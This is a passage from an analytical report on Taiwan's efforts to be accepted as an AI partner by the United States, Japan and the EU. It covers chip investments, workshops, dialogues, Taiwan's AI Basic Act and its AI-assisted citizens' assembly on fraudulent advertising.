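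Signing the original declaration would give Taiwan very little in law. The main gain would be political, because Taiwan would be listed with Britain, Japan and the EU on an intergovernmental text about AI, which did not happen at any of the AI summits. Signing might also help Taipei influence later texts, but this is not guaranteed, since the EU and Germany had signed the first declaration and were still not among the ten governments in San Francisco. It is also unclear whether the five working groups will admit governments outside the ten.

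Taiwan is not missing much money so far either. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not determine how much had been appropriated or spent. A project of up to $50 million would use AI and secure shipping records to speed trusted cargo through customs, starting in Panama. If the trial works, the department may extend it to other Pax Silica "countries and economies", and "economies" could include Taiwan.

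### The trade deal and the chip factories

In January 2026 Taiwan also reached a trade deal with the United States. Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide these firms with $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The deal consists of an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and a memorandum of understanding on investment. On 2 March John Neuffer, head of the American chip industry's main association, told Lai he hoped for the "swift implementation" of both, so at that point they had been concluded but not fully carried out. It is unclear whether they have taken full effect since.

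TSMC added another $100 billion to its American plans in July, bringing its total to $265 billion by the US Commerce Department's count. That figure may overlap with the $250 billion, so adding the two could count some of the money twice.

The investments give Taiwanese firms better access to the American market, because they can avoid certain US tariffs only by producing enough in the United States. They do not give Taiwan's government any formal influence over American AI policy, and they may weaken Taiwan's position in the long run. Many Taiwanese believe in a "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will help defend the island because it needs the chips made there. The Trump administration wants American factories to supply 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity "impossible".

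The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the shield could still grow stronger, because joint investment in AI ties the two industries more closely. It concedes that American pressure to move production has damaged Taiwanese trust. Its optimism seems reasonable for the next few years, though the argument gets weaker as TSMC opens more plants in Arizona. Only one of the six planned there was operating in May 2026, and Taiwan still makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that run AI.

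Taipei argues that the United States needs a partner, whatever it builds at home. In an article for *Foreign Affairs* on 3 November, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung called Taiwan "indispensable" to American ambitions in AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has compared the industry to a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Lin argued that the United States must lead in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to do so. He also rejected Trump's repeated charge that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. Lin said Taiwanese factories lowered costs for American designers and let them turn new ideas into products quickly.

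The State Department's reply was friendly but more limited. A spokesperson called Taiwan a "vibrant democracy" and America's fourth-largest trading partner, welcomed TSMC's new investment, and said that the world "can benefit from engagement with Taiwan". In the remarks China Money Network reported, the spokesperson offered no new role in Pax Silica or any other forum.

### Workshops on AI in Rome and Bern

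The Global Cooperation and Training Framework (GCTF) is a programme of workshops that Taiwan and the United States began in 2015. Japan and Australia have since joined as partners, and Canada joined in 2024. By its tenth anniversary, the GCTF had held more than 90 events for over 10,000 participants from more than 130 countries, according to Taiwan Today's *VP Hsiao speaks at GCTF 10th anniversary event* (2025). Its subjects range from public health to cybersecurity. For events abroad, Taiwan's mission in the host country usually works with the American embassy, so foreign officials and experts can meet Taiwanese counterparts at a professional event without dealing with Taipei alone.

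The GCTF held a workshop on AI and labour in September 2021. At its anniversary event in October 2025, Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim asked the partners to keep working together on AI governance, among other subjects. Two workshops on AI followed in Europe in May 2026.

The Taiwanese and US embassies to the Holy See jointly organised the Rome workshop, "AI and the Future of Work", at the Pontifical Gregorian University on 4 and 5 May. More than 200 people attended, including participants from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the UN Development Programme, according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan stages GCTF AI workshops in Europe* (2026). Taiwan's foreign ministry presented the workshop as a response to Pope Leo XIV's concerns about the ethics of AI. Sister Raffaella Petrini, who heads the government of Vatican City, used her keynote speech to call for a partnership between humans and machines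 based on accountability and education.

Taiwan could thus help choose the subject and speak as a host to people from the leading AI companies and a UN agency, even though the UN's own AI meetings have no place for a Taiwanese delegation. However, attending did not commit the UN or anyone else to anything. Participants at a workshop exchange knowledge and make contacts, but they do not negotiate a text on behalf of their governments, and nobody has to change a law or a product afterwards. The "common understandings" due from the UN Dialogue will not be binding either, but diplomats can cite them in later negotiations, which they can hardly do with a panel discussion.

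The Bern workshop on 7 and 8 May was smaller and more technical. Taiwan's representative office and the US embassy brought together over 80 experts and officials from seven places, including Switzerland, Britain and Japan. Participants discussed supply chains, cybersecurity and AI in medical care, and looked for common ground on managing risks. The location may be useful because Switzerland will host the next AI summit, but so far there is no sign that the workshop has led to an invitation.

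Attendance figures are weak evidence of whether a workshop changed anyone's policy. Taiwan's foreign ministry calls this kind of work "values-based diplomacy". It probably succeeds as diplomacy, because it puts American and Taiwanese envoys on the same platform and gives other governments a low-risk way to take part.

### When Washington talks to Beijing

Critics in Taiwan can point out that this approach depends on a partner that also negotiates with China without including Taiwan. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The two countries have good reasons to talk, since together they develop most of the world's leading models. But Taiwan is not a party to the dialogue, and nothing in the reported terms of the January joint statement requires the United States to consult Taiwan first. If the talks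 ever covered sales of advanced chips to China, they would directly affect Taiwanese manufacturers.

Trump and Xi Jinping met for a third time on 19 November, while attending the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*, had predicted that trade and technology would overshadow Taiwan. They quoted Arthur Zhin-Sheng Wang, a Taiwanese expert on relations with China, who said that for the Trump administration the island "isn't a core issue between the U.S. and China". This could reassure Taipei, because a president who isn't thinking about Taiwan is less likely to trade it away, but he might also give up something important to Taiwan without much thought.

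Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Trump had said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). This is only China's account of what Trump said, but the wording is a long-standing American formula, weaker than saying that Washington "opposes" independence, which Beijing would prefer.

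Hours before Xinhua published its account, Taiwan's government said the island was not the focus of the talks. That was a fair forecast of the meeting as a whole, but Xi still used the meeting to press his case on Taiwan.

There is evidence that day-to-day cooperation can survive such meetings. Most of the experts Wu and Lai consulted thought ties remained strong beneath the rhetoric. In the summer, the American Institute in Taiwan had posted a photograph of joint patrols by the two coast guards, which Washington rarely acknowledges. Arms sales, however, had stalled. Work on AI is probably more like the patrols than the arms sales, since officials and companies do much of it and it needs little attention from the president. Progress in Pax Silica is more vulnerable, because Taiwan's signature would be a public act that Beijing would have to respond to.

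The United States is also not well placed at the moment to help Taiwan join the UN's work on AI. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving 66 international organisations, which the Stimson Center sees as showing a clear preference for acting alone. Washington can invite Taiwan to the groups it runs, but it has less influence over invitations to organisations it has left.

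## How does Taiwan seek acceptance from Japan and Europe as a democratic AI partner?

Japan and the members of the European Union still belong to many of the organisations that the United States is leaving, and the EU has its own binding law on AI. Taiwan therefore wants them to accept it as a democratic AI partner as well as buy its chips. It presents itself as a democracy with an AI law, a public testing centre and experience of using AI to consult its citizens. Japan and Germany have committed large subsidies to Taiwanese chip factories, but Japan and the EU have mostly only held talks with Taiwan on rules for trustworthy AI.

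### Dealing with Japan through two associations

Japan ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1972, when it recognised the People's Republic. Under its one-China policy, it "fully understands and respects" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China but has not endorsed it. The Japan–Taiwan Exchange Association has since handled Japan's affairs in Taiwan. Its Taiwanese counterpart is the Taiwan–Japan Relations Association, and the two can sign agreements without Japan recognising Taiwan's government.

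The chairs of the organisations that handle Taiwan-Japan relations signed two agreements on 4 December 2025, one on customs and one on digital trade, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, Japan sign two deals on customs cooperation, digital trade* (2025). They signed while relations between Tokyo and Beijing were tense. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could warrant a Japanese military response, and China had retaliated with travel advisories, a ban on Japanese seafood and military drills. Shuzo Sumi, the Japanese chair, called Taiwan an "important partner and cherished friend" that shared Japan's democratic values.

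The digital agreement is about commerce. It updates a 2013 arrangement on electronic commerce and covers duty-free electronic transmissions, cross-border data transfers, privacy, network security and the mutual recognition of electronic signatures, according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan, Japan ink pact on digital trade cooperation* (2025). The two sides will also help each other fight online fraud. AI came up only when Taiwan's trade representative, Yang Jen-ni, described the exchanges she expected the agreement to encourage.

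The agreement also protects companies' source code. Such clauses usually stop governments from requiring companies to hand over code before they can sell in a market, often with exceptions for regulators. The part of the agreement closest to AI oversight may therefore limit inspection of developers more than it enables it.

Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, took 154 companies to a trade show in Tokyo in July 2026. CNA reported that he wanted to extend cooperation from chips and AI to critical minerals, supply chains and training. *Taiwan-Japan AI tech forum seeks closer partnerships* (Chuang, 2026) describes an AI forum at the same show that covered applications, chip supply chains and smart manufacturing. Japan's former digital minister, Masaaki Taira, told President Lai that he saw immense potential for cooperation on cybersecurity, according to remarks published by Taiwan's Presidential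 Office. Security is probably the easiest way for Taiwan to extend its cooperation with Japan from chips to AI governance, because the two face many of the same attackers.

### TSMC's factories in Kumamoto

TSMC's first Japanese factory, in Kumamoto on the southern island of Kyushu, began mass production in late 2024, and a second is under construction next door. Both belong to JASM. Under the ownership plan announced in February 2024, TSMC holds about 86.5% of the company, Sony 6%, the car-parts maker Denso 5.5% and Toyota 2%. Japan promised about ¥1.2 trillion ($7.8 billion) in subsidies for the two plants, according to TechNode's *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment* (2025).

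TSMC has since changed its plans for both. It had intended to make 6- to 12-nanometre chips at the second plant, along with some older types. In February 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Takaichi that the plant would instead make 3-nanometre chips, which are newer and denser, because demand for AI was growing. Takaichi called the news "thrilling" and "very meaningful" for economic security, Focus Taiwan reported.

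On 16 October, Japan's industry ministry approved TSMC's new plan to make 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). No company has made 3-nanometre chips in Japan before. The first phase will produce only 6,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, compared with 48,000 under the old plan. When Taiwan's government approved the change in March, it gave a capacity of 15,000, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). The 6,000 and 15,000 figures are probably compatible, because Japan approved only the first phase and TSMC intends to expand if it gets more public money, which the ministry has requested in its 2027 budget.

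| Plant | Chips | Planned monthly output | Public subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 1, open since 2024 | 22–28 nm | 45,000 wafers | Up to ¥476 billion |
| Kumamoto 2, due December 2028 | 3 nm | 6,000 wafers in the first phase | ¥732 billion under the old plan, new sum pending |
| Dresden, due late 2027 | 12–28 nm | 40,000 wafers | €5 billion |

Sony and TSMC have announced a separate venture in Kumamoto to make image sensors that could be used in robots and self-driving vehicles. Sony will invest ¥465 billion for roughly 60% and TSMC ¥282 billion for the rest, according to Fukuoka Now's *Sony and TSMC establish ¥747 billion Kumamoto sensor venture* (2026).

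Japan has committed public money, approved production plans and drawn some of its largest companies into joint ownership. Japan and Taiwan have no comparable arrangement on AI safety. A 2026 opinion article in Taiwan News argued that the two "could extend their technology partnership into AI evaluation and governance", which suggests that even advocates of such cooperation think it has not yet begun.

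### What the European Commission has agreed

The EU deals with Taiwan through an economic and trade office in Taipei and two regular dialogues. The European Commission, the EU's executive, represents the European side in both dialogues.

The EU and Taiwan held their fourth Trade and Investment Dialogue in December 2025. They discussed chip supply chains, economic security, steel and European food exports, and agreed to hold more expert meetings, according to the European Commission's *EU and Taiwan hold fourth Trade and Investment Dialogue* (2025). The Commission's account did not mention AI rules.

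Taiwan and the EU do discuss AI in the other channel, the Dialogue on Digital Economy. AI was on the agenda at the first meeting, in Brussels in June 2019, according to EU Reporter's *1st #Taiwan digital economy dialogue wraps up in Brussels*. The third meeting came only on 23 April 2026, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) described it as a resumption. Three meetings in seven years is a slow pace for a subject that changes as fast as AI. MODA's deputy minister, Isabel Hou, chaired the third meeting with Renate Nikolay, deputy head of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. They covered AI policy, chips, the regulation of online platforms, data governance and undersea cables, according to MODA's *Relaunch of the Taiwan-EU Dialogue on Digital Economy renews cooperation*. MODA reported exchanges of views but no agreement.

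Less than two weeks later, on 5 May, the Commission held its yearly digital meeting with Japan, also in Brussels. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) lists a Commission vice-president and two Japanese ministers among the chairs. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* reports that the two sides committed to concluding an arrangement on AI research and AI safety, and welcomed an agreement to bring Japan into Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

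*Shared Gains, Secure Links* (Ergenc, Senczyszyn and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that the EU's one-China policy makes a formal partnership like Japan's "not politically available" to Taiwan. It recommends channels that do not require diplomatic recognition, starting with an agreement between the European Commission and Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council to jointly fund research.

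Taiwan's diplomatic status explains why it has no partnership with the EU, but it does less to explain why the two have no written agreement on AI. The EU and Taiwan reached an understanding on offshore wind investments in 2024, and Japan signed its digital trade deal with Taiwan through an association. The European Commission could presumably do something similar for AI testing. It may not want to provoke Beijing over a technology more sensitive than wind turbines, or it may not see enough benefit, but public documents do not show which.

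The European Parliament has gone much further than the Commission. In October 2021 it voted by 580 to 26, with 66 abstentions, to urge closer ties with Taiwan. It wanted the Commission to start preparing a bilateral investment agreement and to rename the EU's office in Taipei the "European Union Office in Taiwan". In October 2024 it voted by 432 to 60 to condemn Beijing's use of Resolution 2758 to keep Taiwan out of international bodies and to support Taiwan's meaningful participation in them.

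These resolutions do not bind the Commission, which alone can negotiate trade agreements for the EU. In its account of the December 2025 talks, the Commission made no commitment to an investment agreement, four years after the Parliament asked for one. The votes show that Taiwan's democratic argument persuades a large majority of European legislators, but Taipei has had less success with the officials who could turn that support into an agreement on AI.

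### The factory in Dresden

TSMC holds 70% of the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, its joint venture in Dresden. The German firms Bosch and Infineon and the Dutch firm NXP own 10% each. The factory will cost more than €10 billion, including a €5 billion German subsidy that the European Commission approved in August 2024. It will make chips mainly for cars and industrial machines.

The Dresden plant therefore has little to do with the hardware that trains large AI models. In *Semiconductors in EU–Taiwan Relations*, a study for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, Duchâtel (2026) calls the EU's industrial relationship with Taiwan "largely peripheral" to Taiwan's rise in AI infrastructure. Europe has not had the surge in demand for AI chips that the United States has. European companies matter more as suppliers. For instance, the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines TSMC needs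 to print its most advanced chips.

Duchâtel interviewed forty people in the Taiwanese and European chip industries and found hesitation on both sides. Taiwanese executives see Europe as slow-growing and bureaucratic, with expensive energy and an inconsistent policy on China. Europeans worry about how Beijing might react to ordinary business with Taiwan, a fear Duchâtel considers often exaggerated. One of the study's more practical proposals is to post a DG CONNECT official to the EU's office in Taipei. This could help with AI policy as well as chips, because someone would be responsible for them between the rare formal meetings.

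### A law without penalties and a testing centre

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act's aims include human-centred research, industrial growth, a safe environment for using AI and the protection of fundamental rights, according to *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act clears legislature* (2026), a summary by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO.

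The act sets out seven principles:

- sustainable development and well-being
- human autonomy
- privacy and data governance
- security and safety
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability

European officials would recognise all of these, since the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI use much the same vocabulary. But the EU can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover for the worst breaches of its AI Act, whereas Taiwan's law mostly instructs the government to develop policy, including a system for classifying risks. It imposes "few hard legal obligations", according to the article in Taiwan News.

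According to that article, Japan's AI plan of December 2025 also puts rapid adoption ahead of restraint, so Taiwan's approach is closer to Japan's than to the EU's. This should make it easier to work with Japan, but it weakens any claim that Taiwan offers a model of strict regulation. Taiwan can still argue that a light law is easier to revise while the technology is changing, and that the detailed rules are yet to come.

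MODA opened the AI Evaluation Center in December 2023. Its framework has ten criteria: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. The centre started with language models, checking such things as whether a model answers correctly and consistently and treats groups of people fairly. These checks are useful to a hospital or bank choosing a product. But the centre may not have the access or staff to look for the dangers that the American and British institutes study in the most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

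No foreign government appears to accept the centre's results in place of its own tests, and neither Japan nor the EU has recognised the Basic Act as equivalent to its own rules. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a testing body from outside the EU, however good its work, can certify high-risk systems for the European market only if the EU has an agreement with the country concerned.

Taipei is nonetheless promoting its law abroad. The Global Alliance for Taiwan Technology and Diplomacy published a report on the law to encourage dialogue on AI governance (GATTD, 2026). Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, co-signed the preface. Chia-Mu Yu, a contributor, studies AI safety and works with the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence, whose vice chair attended the New Delhi summit.

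### The citizens' assembly of March 2024

The most distinctive part of Taiwan's case is its use of AI in public consultation. In early 2024, Taiwanese social media were full of fraudulent advertisements, many with AI-generated images of celebrities recommending investments. Quick removal raised a free speech problem. The government did not want officials deciding which posts were true, so MODA, then headed by Audrey Tang, decided to consult the public.

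The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen mobile numbers, inviting people to give their views and to volunteer for an online assembly. It selected about 450 of the volunteers to roughly match the population in age, sex and region. Random invitations reached people who would not have sought out a government consultation, but those who cared about the subject or were comfortable with video calls were still more likely to accept.

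The participants met on 23 March in video rooms of about ten people, on a platform developed at Stanford University. Software took the place of a human chair, managing the queue to speak, limiting the length of each turn and prompting people who had been silent. AI systems also transcribed the discussions and helped to summarise the proposals from each room, so that organisers could compare them within hours. The participants proposed measures, questioned experts and gave their opinions in a survey, and AI made none of the decisions.

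More than 85% supported the main measures, which included requiring platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement, making them compensate victims when they let fraudulent ones run, and taking action against platforms that refused to comply. The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act that July. It requires large platforms to verify advertisers and publish their identities, and makes a platform jointly liable for losses if it fails to remove a fraudulent advertisement after being notified. The authorities can also restrict access to a platform for serious violations. The main proposals became law within four months, although the liability rule is narrower than a general duty to compensate victims.

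These ideas predated the assembly. Taiwan had introduced a disclosure rule for investment advertisements in 2023. The assembly gave the government evidence that a cross-section of citizens accepted a broader rule, which helped counter the objection that it was censoring the internet. It's hard to know how much this sped up the law, because fraud was already a major political issue and few legislators would have wanted to oppose a law against it.

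Foreign governments can adopt the procedure more easily than the Basic Act, because they can copy it without recognising any Taiwanese institution. It is also a better test of Taiwan's claim to be a democratic AI partner, since Taiwan can show what it did and what changed. But most people understand fraudulent advertising from experience, and a day's discussion might not work as well for a question such as when a company should stop training a dangerous model.

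### Tang's diplomacy and the forum in Taipei

Tang had been presenting this kind of work in Europe before the assembly met. On a 2023 visit to Brussels, Tang met DG CONNECT and described Taiwan's part in the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental group that collects public views on how AI should behave, according to MODA's *Minister Audrey Tang visited Belgium to engage in discussions with various sectors*. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked with the group. Taiwan could take part because no member state had to approve the participants.

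Tang left the ministry in May 2024. Tang later recalled that people from the diplomatic community helped launch ROOST, a project for free online safety tools, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Days after the summit, Tang gave a ten-minute talk at a cybersecurity conference in Munich, citing the identity rule for online advertisements as an example of how public consensus can strengthen security. Tang told a reporter there that Taiwan now had to "let the world know in which areas specific multilateral cooperation" was possible, but did not name any such areas, according to Focus Taiwan's *Audrey Tang extols Taiwan after Munich Cyber Security Conference* (2025).

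Later that month Tang asserted that the world "increasingly recognizes Taiwan as a vital partner in AI safety cooperation". This is hard to verify because Tang named no government or agreement. There is some evidence of interest, though. In December 2024 Lin Yi-jing, then deputy digital minister, spoke on a panel in Brussels with a senior Commission official. According to MODA's *Deputy Minister Yi-Jing Lin Attend the International Artificial Intelligence Summit*, he also met the heads of the American and British AI safety institutes and an official of the ITU, the UN agency that Taiwan cannot join. The two institutes test advanced models, and their heads were evidently willing to talk to a Taiwanese minister even though Taiwan is outside the institutes' network.

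The Taiwan Foundation for Democracy also brought foreign guests to Taipei in January 2026 for an "AI x Democracy Forum" hosted by Tang. Local-government participants and international organisations came from Europe, North America and Latin America, and academics debated with AI chatbots about the role of technology in policymaking, according to Boston Global Forum's *Minister Lin Chia-lung touts “tech governance” at AI x Democracy Forum* (2026). Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung linked the end of martial law with the founding of TSMC, both in 1987. Cities are sensible partners for Taipei because a mayor can adopt a consultation method without taking a position on Taiwan's status, but mayors do not negotiate international rules on AI.

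### Capable supplier or trusted partner?

Japan and Europe arguably want Taiwan's factories much more than its ideas. Their money and most detailed commitments have gone to chips, while their engagement with Taiwan on AI governance has produced meetings. Taiwan's government encourages this view by campaigning at the UN with the slogan "Chip in with TAIWAN".

Chiang Tai-chin, director of the Japan Center at Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, argued in the Taipei Times in March 2026 that chips could give Taiwan a way into AI governance. Chiang was worried about the UN Scientific Panel on AI, whose members include Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of Japan's AI Strategy Council. In Chiang's view, Japan can advance its industry's interests while rules are taking shape, but Taiwan has to accept the result. Chiang warned that if large markets adopted the panel's approach to risk, Taiwanese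 software firms could face higher costs, and those that failed to meet safety standards could lose their place in supply chains. Chiang therefore argued that Taiwan should use its strength in chips and computing to build a "trustworthy supply chain" and move from "capable supplier" to "trusted partner".

Chiang probably overstates the panel's power, since its reports are non-prescriptive and Matsuo sits on it in a personal capacity. The proposed remedy also leaves out a step, because a reputation for making reliable chips does not show that a country can judge whether an AI model is safe.

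Taiwan has one good example of moving from making products to setting rules. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs says it worked with TSMC, other partners and SEMI, the chip industry's international association, to launch SEMI E187, a cybersecurity standard for chip-making equipment. TSMC buys a large share of the world's chip-making machines, so it can get suppliers to take the standard seriously. This influence comes from Taiwan's factories, so it would be much weaker over a chatbot designed in California.

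The article in Taiwan News proposes a more modest start with Japan and South Korea. Officials would hold yearly talks through the existing semi-official channels, then develop common methods for evaluating advanced models and a shared way to report serious incidents. The article cites Chip 4, a chip group that Washington proposed in 2022 with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as a warning. The group achieved little because of tensions among its members and pressure from China. Joint testing would be a sensible first step, because two technical agencies can compare results without a treaty. It would also let Japanese evaluators judge the quality of Taiwan's testing firsthand.
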